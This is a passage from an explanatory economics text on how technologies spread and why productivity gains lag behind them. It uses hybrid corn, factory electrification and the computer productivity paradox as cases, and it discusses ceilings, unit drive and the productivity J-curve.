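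The same problem occurred with hybrid corn in Kansas and Louisiana. The corn spread at a speed of 0.45 in both states, but levelled off at 94% of the acreage in Kansas and 53% in Louisiana.

States that adopted hybrid corn quickly tended to have high ceilings, but slow adoption was little help in predicting the ceiling. In Griliches's table, all eight states with a speed above 0.6 had ceilings of at least 90%, probably because high profits raised both. Among the fourteen states with speeds below 0.5, ceilings ranged from 53% to 99%. However, this pattern comes from one technology in different places, and Griliches could measure the speeds properly only after settling on the ceilings. It would be risky to assume that a consumer app with rapid early growth must also reach nearly everyone.

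### Ceilings that move

The calculation above assumes that each product has a fixed ceiling. Griliches doubted this even for corn. He wrote in 1960 that the ceiling would change with better hybrids, better markets for corn and large changes in acreage, though a constant value fitted almost everywhere except in the most marginal areas. He expected adoption in the deep South to level off at roughly 70 to 80%. Three years earlier, he had put the ceilings for Louisiana, Mississippi and South Carolina at between 53% and 60%. The later figure covers a region rather than single states, but it suggests that he had raised his estimate as more data came in.

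A national total would have hidden these differences. Sutch (2011), in *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers’ Adoption*, puts the hybrid share of American corn acreage at about 0.1% in 1933 and 96.3% in 1960. Yet in dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, the share had settled at around 30 to 60%, because hybrids were profitable only on the better or irrigated land.

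Inventions in other fields can also raise the ceiling on a technology's adoption. Knudson (1991), in *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models*, compared two models of how semi-dwarf wheat spread in the United States. One was a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling. The other allowed the ceiling to move, the wheat to improve and farmers to stop growing it. The second model fitted the data better and showed that changes in fertiliser technology had affected how the wheat spread.

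Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter*, turn this idea into a general model in which each technology grows logistically towards a ceiling that rises as related technologies develop, so growth can flatten and then resume. The model is theoretical, and its basic version assumes that ceilings never fall, so it is more useful for showing how a forecast could go wrong than for making one.

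The best evidence about a ceiling therefore tends to come from outside the curve. Griliches could explain much of the variation between areas using the yield of the land and the acres of corn on an average farm, both of which were available separately from the adoption data. For a new product, a forecaster can similarly estimate how many potential users would gain from it at today's price, and how many more would gain if it became cheaper or better. These estimates can be badly wrong, particularly when users haven't yet discovered what the technology is good for, but they at least use information that differs between a niche product and a universal one.

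### Counting users or measuring use

An adoption curve can also level off while a technology's importance is still growing. Suppose half of a country's adults have a payment card and use it ten times a year. Later, 60% have a card and use it a hundred times a year. The share of adopters has risen by a fifth, but card payments per adult have risen twelvefold.

Early in a technology's spread, counting users is more likely to exaggerate how much it is used. Most Iowa farmers first tried hybrid corn on a small part of their land, and almost none planted all their corn with hybrids the first time. The share of farmers who had tried hybrid seed would therefore have been well above the share of corn acreage planted with it. Griliches avoided this problem by measuring acreage. The share of land planted with hybrids cannot exceed 100%, but the number of phone calls, flights or card payments per person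 has no such limit.

In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) tested whether S-curves also describe use. Their data covered about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and came from an early version of the historical database behind the cross-country lag estimates. Most of their measures, such as passenger-kilometres flown per head, reflected both how many people used a technology and how heavily they used it. They tried to fit a logistic curve to each of 5,700 country-technology pairs and judged it a poor description of 3,507 of them (62%).

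The failures were of several kinds:

- For 23% of all pairs, they could not fit a curve at all, probably because the data had too little bend.
- In 462 pairs, use per head fell even though nothing better seemed to be replacing the technology. The number of cars in Tanzania, for example, grew more slowly than the population.
- In 210 pairs, the fitted curve put the start of adoption before the technology's invention.
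- In 294 pairs, it put the start implausibly late.
- In 1,171 pairs, the technology belonged to a group that had no fixed ceiling in the researchers' judgement, such as electricity, telephones and air travel.

The 62% figure probably overstates the case against the logistic. A third of the failures come from the last group, which the researchers chose by looking at plots and thinking about the technologies rather than by a statistical test. Some of the curves they could not fit may also have been ordinary S-curves at an early stage. The broader finding is still convincing, because there is no reason for the number of flights per person to stop at any particular level.

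The study also shows why a close fit is poor evidence for a forecast. Where Comin and colleagues could fit a logistic, it explained more than 90% of the variation in 92% of cases, including many they later rejected. Almost any smooth rising curve will closely match another rising series. The cases where they could not fit a logistic at all illustrate the ceiling problem, because very different ceilings fit equally well when the data have no bend.

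### New technologies in job advertisements

Most adoption studies follow one technology or a few dozen hand-picked ones. Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, used a computer search of texts to identify 1,286 technologies. They began with two-word phrases from about three million American patents and removed any that appeared in a large sample of English from before 1970. They kept phrases from heavily cited patents and used Wikipedia to separate technologies, such as fingerprint sensors, from new problems and management jargon. They searched for the remaining phrases in about 200 million American job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 and found 51 million that mentioned at least one technology.

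Each technology has an "emergence year", the year when patents mentioning it became numerous, before growing by at least 10% a year for five years. This date marks a burst of invention rather than technical arrival. For machine learning it is 1994, long before most firms could buy a useful product based on it.

Jobs involving a new technology spread slowly from the places that developed it. Silicon Valley and the cities between Boston and Washington produced 56% of the technologies that company executives discussed most with investors. In the decade after a technology emerged, the geographical concentration of its jobs fell by 18.5%. Kalyani and colleagues estimated that the jobs would take more than 50 years to spread fully across the country. This estimate calls for some caution because they could follow each technology for at most ten years and had to infer the rest by comparing younger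 technologies with older ones. Extending the first decade's decline in a straight line also gives a similar figure. If concentration instead fell by 18.5% of its remaining level every decade, more than a third of it would be left after 50 years.

Among jobs that mentioned a technology, the share requiring a college degree also fell slowly, from 57% in the year the technology emerged to about 50% thirty years later. Jobs that involved using the technology spread across the country faster than jobs in its research, development and production, which stayed near the original centres for decades.

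This unevenness makes a national curve still harder to extrapolate. If 5% of a country's firms use a technology, they might be spread evenly, or they might be half the firms in a few cities that together hold a tenth of the country's firms. In the second case, growth could slow as adoption in those cities nears its limit, then pick up again when firms elsewhere begin to adopt. Job advertisements can't show how many firms use a technology, because they cover vacancies rather than existing jobs, and employers stop mentioning a technology once they take it for granted, as they have with electricity.

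The study also shows roughly how much technologies with promising beginnings can differ in later importance. All 1,286 technologies had a burst of patenting, but the 276 that came up in more than 100 company earnings calls accounted for about 77% of the job advertisements, averaging about 142,000 each. Technologies that came up in fewer than ten calls, such as the ultrasonic horn, averaged about 1,200. Some of the less common ones may have been too young in the 2010s to spread far, while others were probably already close to their ceilings.

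## Why did electric power take forty years to raise factory productivity?

Electric power took about forty years to raise factory productivity because manufacturers at first used it to turn machinery laid out for steam. The large gains came later, from factories with a different layout, but few owners would scrap a working factory to build one. In 1919 electric motors supplied just over half of the capacity that drove American factory machinery, yet total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for three decades.

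The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous as a precedent for computers, remarking that in 1900 people could see dynamos, the machines that generate electricity, everywhere except in the economic statistics (David 1989). His explanation works well for factories but less well for national growth, because wages and investment rose at the same time and not every country that electrified had a surge in growth.

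### From Edison's lamp to the 1920s

Thomas Edison lit his first filament lamp in October 1879. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) dates the first central generating stations to 1881, though Edison's Pearl Street station in New York began commercial operation only in September 1882, according to *Invention & Technology*. Electricity probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), which draws heavily on engineers' accounts from the time.

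In 1885, when most motors delivered less than one horsepower, Frank Sprague introduced the first reliable and efficient direct-current motors above that size. By late 1886, about 250 of them were running in American cities. So 1885 is a reasonable date for the motor's technical arrival, but only for small jobs, because the largest of these motors delivered 15 horsepower and a big textile mill needed hundreds.

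The table sets Devine's figures for motors beside productivity indexes for American manufacturing, which he took from the economist John Kendrick.

| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | about 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
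| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Factory output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half by 1929. Over that last decade, factories increased their output by 64% while using 5% fewer hours of labour and only 8% more capital. With capital weighted by one third and labour by two thirds, total factor productivity rose by about 65%, or 5.2% a year. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) gives almost the same rate, 5.3% a year, up from 0.2% a year between 1909 and 1919.

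### From line shafts to separate motors

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine usually drove every machine. It turned iron or steel line shafts, typically three inches thick, which ran below the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in parallel rows. More belts ran through holes in the ceiling to the floors above. The whole system turned all day even if only a few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop a room or the entire factory. Estimates from the time suggest that just turning the shafts used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. To keep machines close to the engine, owners built upwards, with floors strong enough to carry heavy equipment.

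The earliest electric factories kept nearly all of the steam-era system. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, which an engineering professor visited in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. Power came by overhead line from a dam upriver, so the mill no longer depended on its steam engines, but nothing changed on the factory floor. Some older plants still worked this way in the 1960s.

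In group drive, which spread from the 1890s, each motor turned a short line shaft that served one group of machines. In one of the first large installations, at General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, 43 motors turned 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet each. Managers could switch off power to an idle department, bring related machines together in one shop and add wings to a building at any angle. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3% of a product's cost, so the direct saving was less than 1% of that cost.

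Unit drive gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts. Under group drive, machines still had to stand along a common shaft, and because the system was most efficient when they ran at similar speeds, owners were encouraged to group them by speed rather than in the order they were used. With unit drive, a metal part could go straight from the lathe to the drill to the grinder. Cranes could travel overhead in the space that belts had filled, and workers could move a machine without stopping its neighbours.

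Unit drive also made it practical to put the whole factory on one storey, because machines no longer had to be near the engine. The walls and roof no longer had to support heavy shafting, so builders could use lighter structures. Materials could move through the plant on one level, with less carrying back and forth. David and Wright point out that these changes saved capital both by making the building cheaper and by keeping the machines running for more of the day.

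Manufacturers told engineering meetings that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Devine quotes these reports from a 1901 summary. They probably exaggerate the usual gain, since they came from firms that had chosen to convert and were pleased enough with the results to report them. But even a 5% gain would have been worth far more than the fuel savings.

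The main drawback of unit drive was the cost of the motors. Suppose ten machines each need 5 horsepower at their busiest but average only 0.7. Together they average 7 horsepower, and they rarely all work hard at once, so one 10-horsepower motor could drive them as a group with a safety margin. Separate motors would need a combined capacity of 50 horsepower. Devine reports that in practice unit drive needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive. Equipping a plant for unit drive usually cost somewhat more than for group drive, even after the saving on shafts.

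### Why owners kept the old plant

By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large machine tools, but it became the most common system only after the First World War. David and Wright attribute the delay largely to steam- and water-powered factories still in good working order. Owners had already paid for these factories, so replacing one was worthwhile only if the savings in running costs would cover the cost of building the new one.

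Suppose an old steam factory spends $50 on wages and $40 on other running costs for each item it makes. A new electrified factory would spend $40 and $35, plus $20 per item to pay for its building and equipment. A firm with no factory would choose electricity, because a new electric plant costs $95 per item in total and a new steam plant at least $110. The owner of the old factory would keep the steam engine, because running it costs $90 per item and replacing the factory would raise that to $95. Both decisions are sensible, so how fast a better technology spreads depends mainly on how fast firms build new factories.

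Cheap power from central stations changed this calculation. Alternating current let utilities send power over long distances, and steam turbines made large generators much cheaper per unit of capacity. Utilities merged small local systems into regional networks, helped by the shift of regulation from towns to states. Factories bought 36% of the electricity for their motors in 1909 and 57% in 1919. By then, the price had fallen substantially in real terms.

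The lower price can't have mattered much by itself, given how little factories spent on power. The larger benefit was probably that a new factory no longer needed its own engines and generators. If that cut the new plant's total cost in the example by $6 per item, to $89, replacing the old factory would pay. Small manufacturers gained most, since many could not afford a power plant and had rented shaft power along with their floor space. Some utilities also provided advice with the electricity. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and to design and install the system free of charge.

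Part of the delay arose because suppliers had not yet finished the technology, a problem separate from that of old buildings. In 1901 toolmakers did not generally build machines for direct connection to a motor. Three years later, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their models, and a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend. The alternating-current motor, on sale from 1892, was cheaper and simpler than the older kind, but operators could not easily vary its speed. It suited factories better once they had more specialised machines that ran at nearly constant speeds.

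### Evidence for electricity's part in the surge

If electrification caused the productivity surge of the 1920s, the surge should appear in most industries, because almost all of them used machinery. David and Wright found that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups between 1909–19 and 1919–29. The exception, transport equipment, had grown unusually fast in the earlier decade. They borrow a comparison from the economist Arnold Harberger, who likened broad productivity growth to yeast and scattered growth to mushrooms. Growth in the 1920s fit the yeast pattern, while Harberger's own figures for the 1970s and 1980s showed scattered growth.

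But the breadth of the acceleration is weak evidence that electric power caused it, because a recovery from wartime disruption or a rise in wages would also have affected most industries. The comparison also starts from a decade of very poor productivity growth, which makes a later acceleration more likely whatever the cause.

Between 1899 and 1909, capital per unit of output rose in all seventeen industry groups that David and Wright examined. In the 1920s it fell in all but two, as one would expect if factories were getting rid of shafts, engines and heavy buildings. Output per unit of capital also rose more in industries that had electrified more of their power, and this relationship grew stronger over the decade. David calculated that growth in electric motor capacity could statistically account for about half of the roughly five-percentage-point rise in annual manufacturing productivity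 growth.

These are still correlations. An industry with booming sales would build new factories, fit them with the latest motors and run them close to capacity, so it would show both more electrification and higher output per unit of capital even if the motors contributed little. This objection is weaker for Britain, where the pattern appeared under poor business conditions.

### Dearer labour and the investment boom

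David and Wright attribute the rise in productivity to changes in the labor market as well as to electricity. In the decade before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year moved to the United States. The war interrupted this migration, and new laws then largely ended it. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to general prices than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about hiring, and workers changed jobs less often.

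Higher wages would also have given owners less reason to keep the old factories. In the earlier example, before any saving from central power, a 50% rise in wages brings the cost per item to $115 in both the old plant and the new one. Any larger rise makes the new plant cheaper. Higher wages were therefore partly a rival explanation for the surge and partly a reason for owners to electrify, which makes it very hard to separate their effect from that of electrification.

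David and Wright found that output per worker and output per unit of capital tended to rise together across industries in the 1920s. If firms had merely replaced workers with machines, one would expect output per worker to rise and output per unit of capital to fall. David and Wright argue that reorganised factories used both labour and capital more efficiently, and that employers valued reliable, long-serving workers more because a mistake in a tightly connected plant could disrupt everyone's work. High investment in the 1920s also let firms build such plants from scratch.

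### Did other countries have the same surge?

Data from other countries can show whether electrification raised productivity without American immigration policy. The estimates below come from David and Wright and from Ristuccia and Solomou's *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (2002). The German row shows output per worker, so it can be compared over time but not with the other rows.

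| Country | Measure in manufacturing | Earlier growth per year | Later growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Total factor productivity | 0.7% (1889–1909) | 5.3% (1919–29) |
| Britain | Total factor productivity | 0.6% (1873–1913) | 1.9% (1924–37) |
| Japan | Total factor productivity | 2.2% (1908–20) | 4.3% (1920–30) |
| Germany | Output per worker | 2.1% (1885–1913) | 2.8% (1925–38) |

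Britain's timing and use of capital fit this explanation. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board only in 1926, and engineers built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933. Productivity grew faster after 1929 than in the five years before. Capital per unit of output fell in every manufacturing group between 1924 and 1937, including growing industries such as vehicles, where the use of spare capacity left over from better times could hardly explain the fall.

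Between 1913 and 1924, manufacturing wages rose by about 4.5% a year relative to wholesale prices in both Britain and the United States, but productivity accelerated far less in Britain. Expensive labour alone therefore cannot explain the surge in American productivity. David and Wright suggest that American firms had more experience of high wages and could hire more high-school graduates, who learned new routines quickly. British manufacturers also faced an overvalued pound and the loss of export markets.

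Japan's figures look supportive but depend on the estimates used. The series in the table peaks in the 1920s, while an older one shows slower growth in that decade than in the years on either side. Ristuccia and Solomou measured output per worker and found that it grew only 0.4% a year from 1916 to 1927, then 3.1% a year until 1938. Germany is the clearest exception. Its growth between the wars was no faster, statistically, than in its better periods before 1914, although its factories used about as much electricity per worker as Britain's. In 2002 Ristuccia and Solomou concluded that electrification was possibly necessary for a lasting acceleration but certainly not sufficient. They attributed Germany's result to war losses, hyperinflation and economic controls.

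They also questioned the American dates. After separating the long-run trend in output per worker from the business cycle, they found that the trend accelerated between 1906 and 1924 and then levelled off at a higher rate. Averaged over full cycles, growth rose from 1.3% a year in 1889–1906 to 2.2% in 1906–29. David and Wright, comparing 1899–1914 with 1919–29, had found a jump from 1.5% to 5.1%, and argued that the business cycle did not explain it. Even so, much of the jump appears to have been temporary, because David and Wright also reported that total factor productivity growth in American manufacturing dropped back to just under 2% a year in 1929–37. That was still well above the prewar rate, and a temporary burst is what one would expect when many firms make a one-off change to their factories.

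### Later tests of the electricity story

In a later paper, *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou became much more sceptical. They added France to the comparison and found no general productivity boost from electrification across the five countries. They then looked at 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935 and found that the correlation between electricity use and output per worker was moderate at best and weak on many measures.

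The British test is less damaging than it sounds, because it covers only five years, including a deep slump, and the effect supposedly takes decades. Electricity per worker is also a poor guide to factory layout, since an industry that uses electricity for heat or chemical processes can consume a lot without rearranging its factories. The international comparison is harder to dismiss. David and Wright had written that by the late 1930s electric power was about as widespread in British manufacturing as in American, but an American factory worker still used roughly three times as much electricity as a European one for most of the interwar period. Both statements can be true, since factories can run most of their machinery on electricity and still differ greatly in how much they use per worker. British factories still used less per worker, perhaps because they paid about 50% more for power in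 1935.

David and Wright had partly anticipated the criticism. They saw no reason to expect the same technology to have equally large effects in countries with different schools, wages and economic conditions. This is a reasonable defence of electricity's role in the United States, but it makes the American case less useful for prediction. If the gain depends so heavily on local conditions, a technology's arrival is a poor guide to how much a particular economy will benefit.

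Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, also challenged the story by rebuilding the American productivity figures for 1899 to 1941. Kendrick's estimates had not allowed enough for better-educated workers within each occupation. After correcting for this, they found that total factor productivity in the private economy grew by 1.3% a year instead of 1.7%. They attributed just under 40% of that growth to the technologies that the economist Robert Gordon calls the great inventions, of which electricity is only one. Large sectors such as construction, farming and food processing sometimes contributed a good deal too.

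Bakker and colleagues also ran a regression similar to David's to see whether electricity had raised productivity in the industries that used it. They rejected such spillovers as the main driver of growth, which they attributed mostly to an American economy in which efficient firms readily displaced weaker ones. Still, by their estimates, the great inventions could account for 55% of productivity growth in the 1930s if spillovers are included, compared with about 44% if they are not. The difference is roughly 0.2 percentage points of the 1.86% annual growth.

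These results refute the idea that electricity caused most American productivity growth in the early twentieth century. They are weaker evidence about manufacturing in the 1920s, because the 40% covers the whole private economy over four decades. The contributions of electricity and education are also hard to separate. If electrified factories worked better with literate staff, some of the growth that Bakker and colleagues assign to one or the other depended on both.

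### How long was the lag?

The forty years run from Edison's lamp to the start of the surge. Other starting points are at least as defensible.

| Start of the count | Year | Years until 1919 |
|---|---|---|
| Edison's first filament lamp | 1879 | 40 |
| Power on sale from Pearl Street | 1882 | 37 |
| Reliable motors above one horsepower | 1885 | 34 |
| Alternating-current motors on sale | 1892 | 27 |
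| Utilities have more generating capacity than all other industrial plants | about 1914 | 5 |

With technical arrival dated to 1885, the lag is 34 years. It falls to 21 if Ristuccia and Solomou are right that the lasting acceleration in productivity began around 1906. But electricity is then a less convincing cause of the acceleration's start, because electric motors still supplied no more than a quarter of the power driving factory machinery in 1909.

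There is strong evidence of a long lag between the first motors and the reorganised factory, whichever date is used. Engineers described the advantages of unit drive in the 1890s, but records of motors, machine tools and power supply show that most factories could not or did not exploit them until after the First World War. The American case does not provide a standard lag for other technologies, or even for electricity in other countries. Japanese cotton mills were using electric motors by 1903 and began to adopt unit drive widely in the 1920s, about twenty years later. They could buy equipment that others had already developed, while the American lag includes the years engineers spent developing it.

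## Did computers repeat the delay?

Computers repeated the delay in the United States, but the gain that followed was smaller than electricity's. American firms had been buying computers for more than forty years when productivity growth accelerated around 1995. It slowed again from around 2004, and economists still disagree about how much computers contributed to either change.

### The figures behind Solow's remark

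In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American labour productivity grew by 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.1% a year afterwards, according to *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998). Output per hour doubles in 24 years at the earlier rate and in 63 years at the later one. Total factor productivity growth fell from 1.9% a year to 0.2%.

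The Solow paradox combines two puzzles: why growth fell after 1973, and why computers did not raise it again. Computers could not have had much to do with the fall, because they made up just 0.6% of the value of American business equipment and buildings in 1975, according to Oliner and Sichel's *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994). The economist Zvi Griliches later called the slowdown "a problem, but not a computer problem". Most of the debate was about the second puzzle, and economists offered four main answers.

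### Four explanations

Paul David thought firms had not yet reorganised around the computer, just as manufacturers in 1900 had not yet reorganised around the electric motor. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), he writes that firms in the 1970s could buy computers built for a single job, such as word processors for contracts and insurance forms. Personal computers displaced these machines in the mid-1980s because they could run many kinds of software. But because they weren't designed for a particular task, they needed a lot of adapting, and many firms put them on desks without changing how people worked. Often they served as little more than screens for the old mainframe. David thought productivity growth was likely to recover strongly once firms had retrained their staff and redesigned their work, though he gave no date and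 warned that nothing guaranteed it.

Oliner and Sichel had a simpler answer, which was that firms did not yet have enough computers to matter. They used growth accounting, which divides output growth among the inputs that produced it:

computers' contribution to growth = computers' share of income × growth of the computer stock

Between 1970 and 1992, the American stock of computers, adjusted for quality, grew by 27.6% a year, but computers earned only 0.6% of business income. Multiplying the two figures suggests that computers added about 0.17 percentage points a year to output growth. The year-by-year calculation gave 0.16 points, out of total growth of 2.77%. Their share of income was small even though each dollar's worth of computers had to earn about 37 cents a year, against 15 cents for other equipment and buildings, because computers lost value so quickly.

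Oliner and Sichel then tried more generous assumptions, including large benefits to other firms and unusually high returns to the buyer. None raised hardware's contribution above 0.4 points. Adding software and computer staff to the basic calculation could roughly double its estimate. They concluded that rapid growth in purchases of hardware and software would probably not, by itself, speed up output growth much.

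Their calculation is a convincing reason not to have expected much from computers in the 1980s. But as Triplett pointed out, it explains little about total factor productivity, because growth accounting counts computers as an input and separates their contribution from gains in efficiency.

The third explanation was that computers had raised output in ways the statistics missed. Banks, insurers and shops bought many of the computers, and their output is hard to measure. Triplett gives the example of an American toy company that uses computers and cheap communications to design toys domestically, have factories in Asia make them and ship them straight to large retailers. Its profits may rise sharply, but only its head office remains in the United States, and statisticians have no good measure of what a head office produces.

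Measurement errors could explain the slowdown only if they grew after 1973, and they seem not to have grown enough. Industries with hard-to-measure output rose from about 50% of the private economy in 1947–69 to 60% in 1969–90. Even on extreme assumptions, David could attribute only 12% of the slowdown in labour productivity to this shift. He also considered a 1997 commission's finding that the American consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year, which would make real output seem to grow more slowly than it did. Even if all of that error had first appeared in 1966 and affected the entire economy, it would leave 0.3 points of a 1.4-point fall in total factor productivity growth unexplained.

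David found it more plausible that computers had made the statistics worse by helping firms launch new products. Price indexes tend to include a product only after its steepest price cuts. By a rough calculation, new products rose from 9% to 46% of the items in an average American supermarket between 1975 and 1992. This mismeasurement could have hidden some growth, but a problem that builds up over years does not fit a slowdown as abrupt as the one in 1973.

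The most pessimistic explanation was that computers were not very productive. Robert Gordon argued that they would never match the great inventions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. There was plenty of evidence of waste. Triplett quotes a 1998 report in the *Wall Street Journal* that companies abandoned 42% of their information technology projects before completion, and that about half of all technology projects disappointed chief executives. Triplett also thought that firms had computerised their most valuable tasks first. As a student he had to wait to use the university's expensive computer, but by 1998 the one on his desk sat idle until he needed it, because computing had become cheap enough to use for things of little value.

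### The surge from 1995 to 2004

US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures published in 2000 show how growth changed in the private business sector. The labour productivity figure is the sum of the rows below it.

| Percentage points a year | 1979–90 | 1990–95 | 1995–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in labour productivity | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| From information technology equipment and software | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
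| From other capital | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| From a more skilled workforce | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| From total factor productivity | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Labour productivity growth rose by one percentage point after 1995. Investment in information technology contributed 0.4 points of this rise and total factor productivity 0.8, while the contributions of the other two components fell slightly. Some of the gain in total factor productivity came from computer manufacturers becoming much more efficient. Oliner and Sichel calculated in 2000 that using information technology and making computers together accounted for about two thirds of the rise in labour productivity growth.

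Gordon was not persuaded. He estimated that the economic boom accounted for 0.5 points of a 1.3-point acceleration in labour productivity, since firms work their staff and equipment harder when demand is strong. Outside durable goods manufacturing, which includes computers, he attributed three quarters of a 0.86-point acceleration to the boom, leaving only about 0.2 points for any lasting improvement among firms that used computers rather than made them. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh replied that he had attributed too much to the boom. Productivity kept growing quickly through the 2001 recession, which supported their view.

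Computers did not lift productivity growth for long. American labour productivity grew by close to 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, but Basker and Simcoe put its growth from then until 2017 at 1.3% a year. Syverson (2022), in slides titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, counted slowdowns after 2004 in 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In 2013 Oliner and Sichel, with David Byrne, found that information technology was still adding to American growth, but less than in the previous decade.

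Each of the four explanations proved at least partly wrong in these years. Oliner and Sichel were probably right about the 1980s, but their forecast assumed that computers would remain a small part of the capital stock, and it failed because firms greatly increased their spending on information technology. Information technology equipment and software rose from 9% of American business investment in 1990 to 22% in 1999, according to Bosworth and Triplett's *What's New About the New Economy?* (2001).

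David correctly expected a resurgence, but his theory is hard to test because it did not say when the resurgence would start, how large it would be or when it would end. A productivity slump in 1995 would have fitted the theory as well as one in 1985. Mismeasurement gave no reason to expect official growth to rise suddenly by a percentage point. It also does poorly as an explanation for the slowdown after 2004. A draft paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), cites earlier work by Syverson which found that uncounted benefits, such as those of free digital services, were probably too small.

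Gordon underestimated how long the surge would last, but his broader view looked better in 2017 than it had in 2000. The gain faded within a decade while computers kept improving, which is strange if computers were as important as electricity. The main reply is that firms had begun another round of investment that the statistics did not include.

### The productivity J-curve

Training people and redesigning their work, like buying a machine, costs money now and brings benefits later. But statisticians count a new machine as output and leave out most training and redesign. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that this distorts productivity figures in both directions. While firms are building these intangible assets, measured productivity is too low because part of what workers produce goes uncounted. When the assets begin to raise output, measured productivity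 grows too fast because there is no visible increase in inputs. The error in measured productivity falls below zero and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

Suppose an economy with a fixed workforce and stock of machines produces 100 units of goods a year. For five years, it uses 5 units' worth of work a year for training and redesign. Each unit of this investment adds 0.2 units to output in every later year.

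| Year | Total output | Training and redesign | Measured output | Growth in total output | Growth in measured output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 95 | 0% | −5.0% |
| 2 | 101 | 5 | 96 | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 102 | 5 | 97 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 103 | 5 | 98 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 104 | 5 | 99 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 6 | 105 | 0 | 105 | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| 7 | 105 | 0 | 105 | 0% | 0% |

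In year 1, people work as hard and produce as much as before, but measured output falls by 5%. In year 6 measured output rises sharply, mostly because workers have gone back to making things that statisticians count. Measured total factor productivity is then 5% higher than at the start, because the same workers and machines produce 5% more measured output. But the whole increase is a return on 25 units of earlier investment. An accountant who counted that investment as capital, with a normal return of 0.2 units a year on each unit, would find no gain in efficiency.

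Firms do not all start and stop investing in training and redesign at the same time. If an economy took ten years to move 5% of its output into that work, measured growth would be about half a percentage point a year too low, which would look like a decade of slow growth rather than a slump.

There is good evidence from individual firms that such investment is large. David notes that owning a personal computer may cost a business ten times its purchase price. In 1993 Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt estimated from survey data for 1987–91 that computers in large American firms earned a gross return of 81% a year, more than double the 37% needed to match the profitability of other equipment. Later studies found that most of this excess came from investments made alongside the computers, in skilled staff, training and reorganisation.

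Brynjolfsson and colleagues use stock market values to estimate the effect on the whole economy. If firms that buy $1 million of computers typically become worth $3 million more, the extra $2 million suggests that investors value assets missing from the accounts. The researchers treat these assets largely as intangible investment. After adjusting for the intangibles related to computer hardware and software, they find that American total factor productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed. Syverson puts the effect of hardware alone at 3.7% in 2016, so most of the gap comes from software.

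The estimate is large but does not solve the Solow paradox. Spread evenly over forty years, a gap of 15.9% amounts to less than 0.4 points of growth a year, while total factor productivity growth fell by 1.7 points after 1973. The estimate also depends on investors being right. A share price can rise because a firm has trained its staff well, but also because the firm has gained a monopoly or buyers are too optimistic.

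The J-curve is also hard to test against history because it can explain slow growth as a period of investment and fast growth as a period of payoff. It would therefore fit the years before 1995, the surge and the slowdown after 2004 almost equally well. Testing it requires measuring the hidden investment separately, and the stock market is an indirect way to do that.

### Is electricity a good comparison?

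Triplett rejected the comparison with electricity because computers became cheap much faster. By 1998 the price of computing power had fallen more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years, or roughly 15% a year. The price of electricity, by David's own account, began to fall only in its fourth decade.

Triplett argued that this price difference made the two technologies spread in opposite orders. Because electricity was expensive, factories beside a stream kept their water wheels, and electricity went first to new uses and new places. Computers quickly replaced mechanical calculators and punched-card sorters, and new uses came afterwards. If computers took over the valuable old tasks first, it would be wrong to expect large gains from the later uses.

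His account of electricity is too simple. At the Taftville mill, for example, an electric motor simply took over the work of the steam engines. His argument about old equipment is stronger. A steam-powered factory could last for decades, but firms scrap computers after a few years, so old equipment cannot have held those firms back for long.

David replied that the price of electricity should be compared with the combined price of hardware and software, since businesses need both, rather than with the price of a computer chip. Daniel Sichel had estimated that this combined price fell by 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993. That was some twenty years after the microprocessor, which David took as the start of the modern computer. At a similar stage, from 1892 to 1902, the price of electricity fell by 1.3% a year. It then fell by 6.8% a year over the next decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to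 1920.

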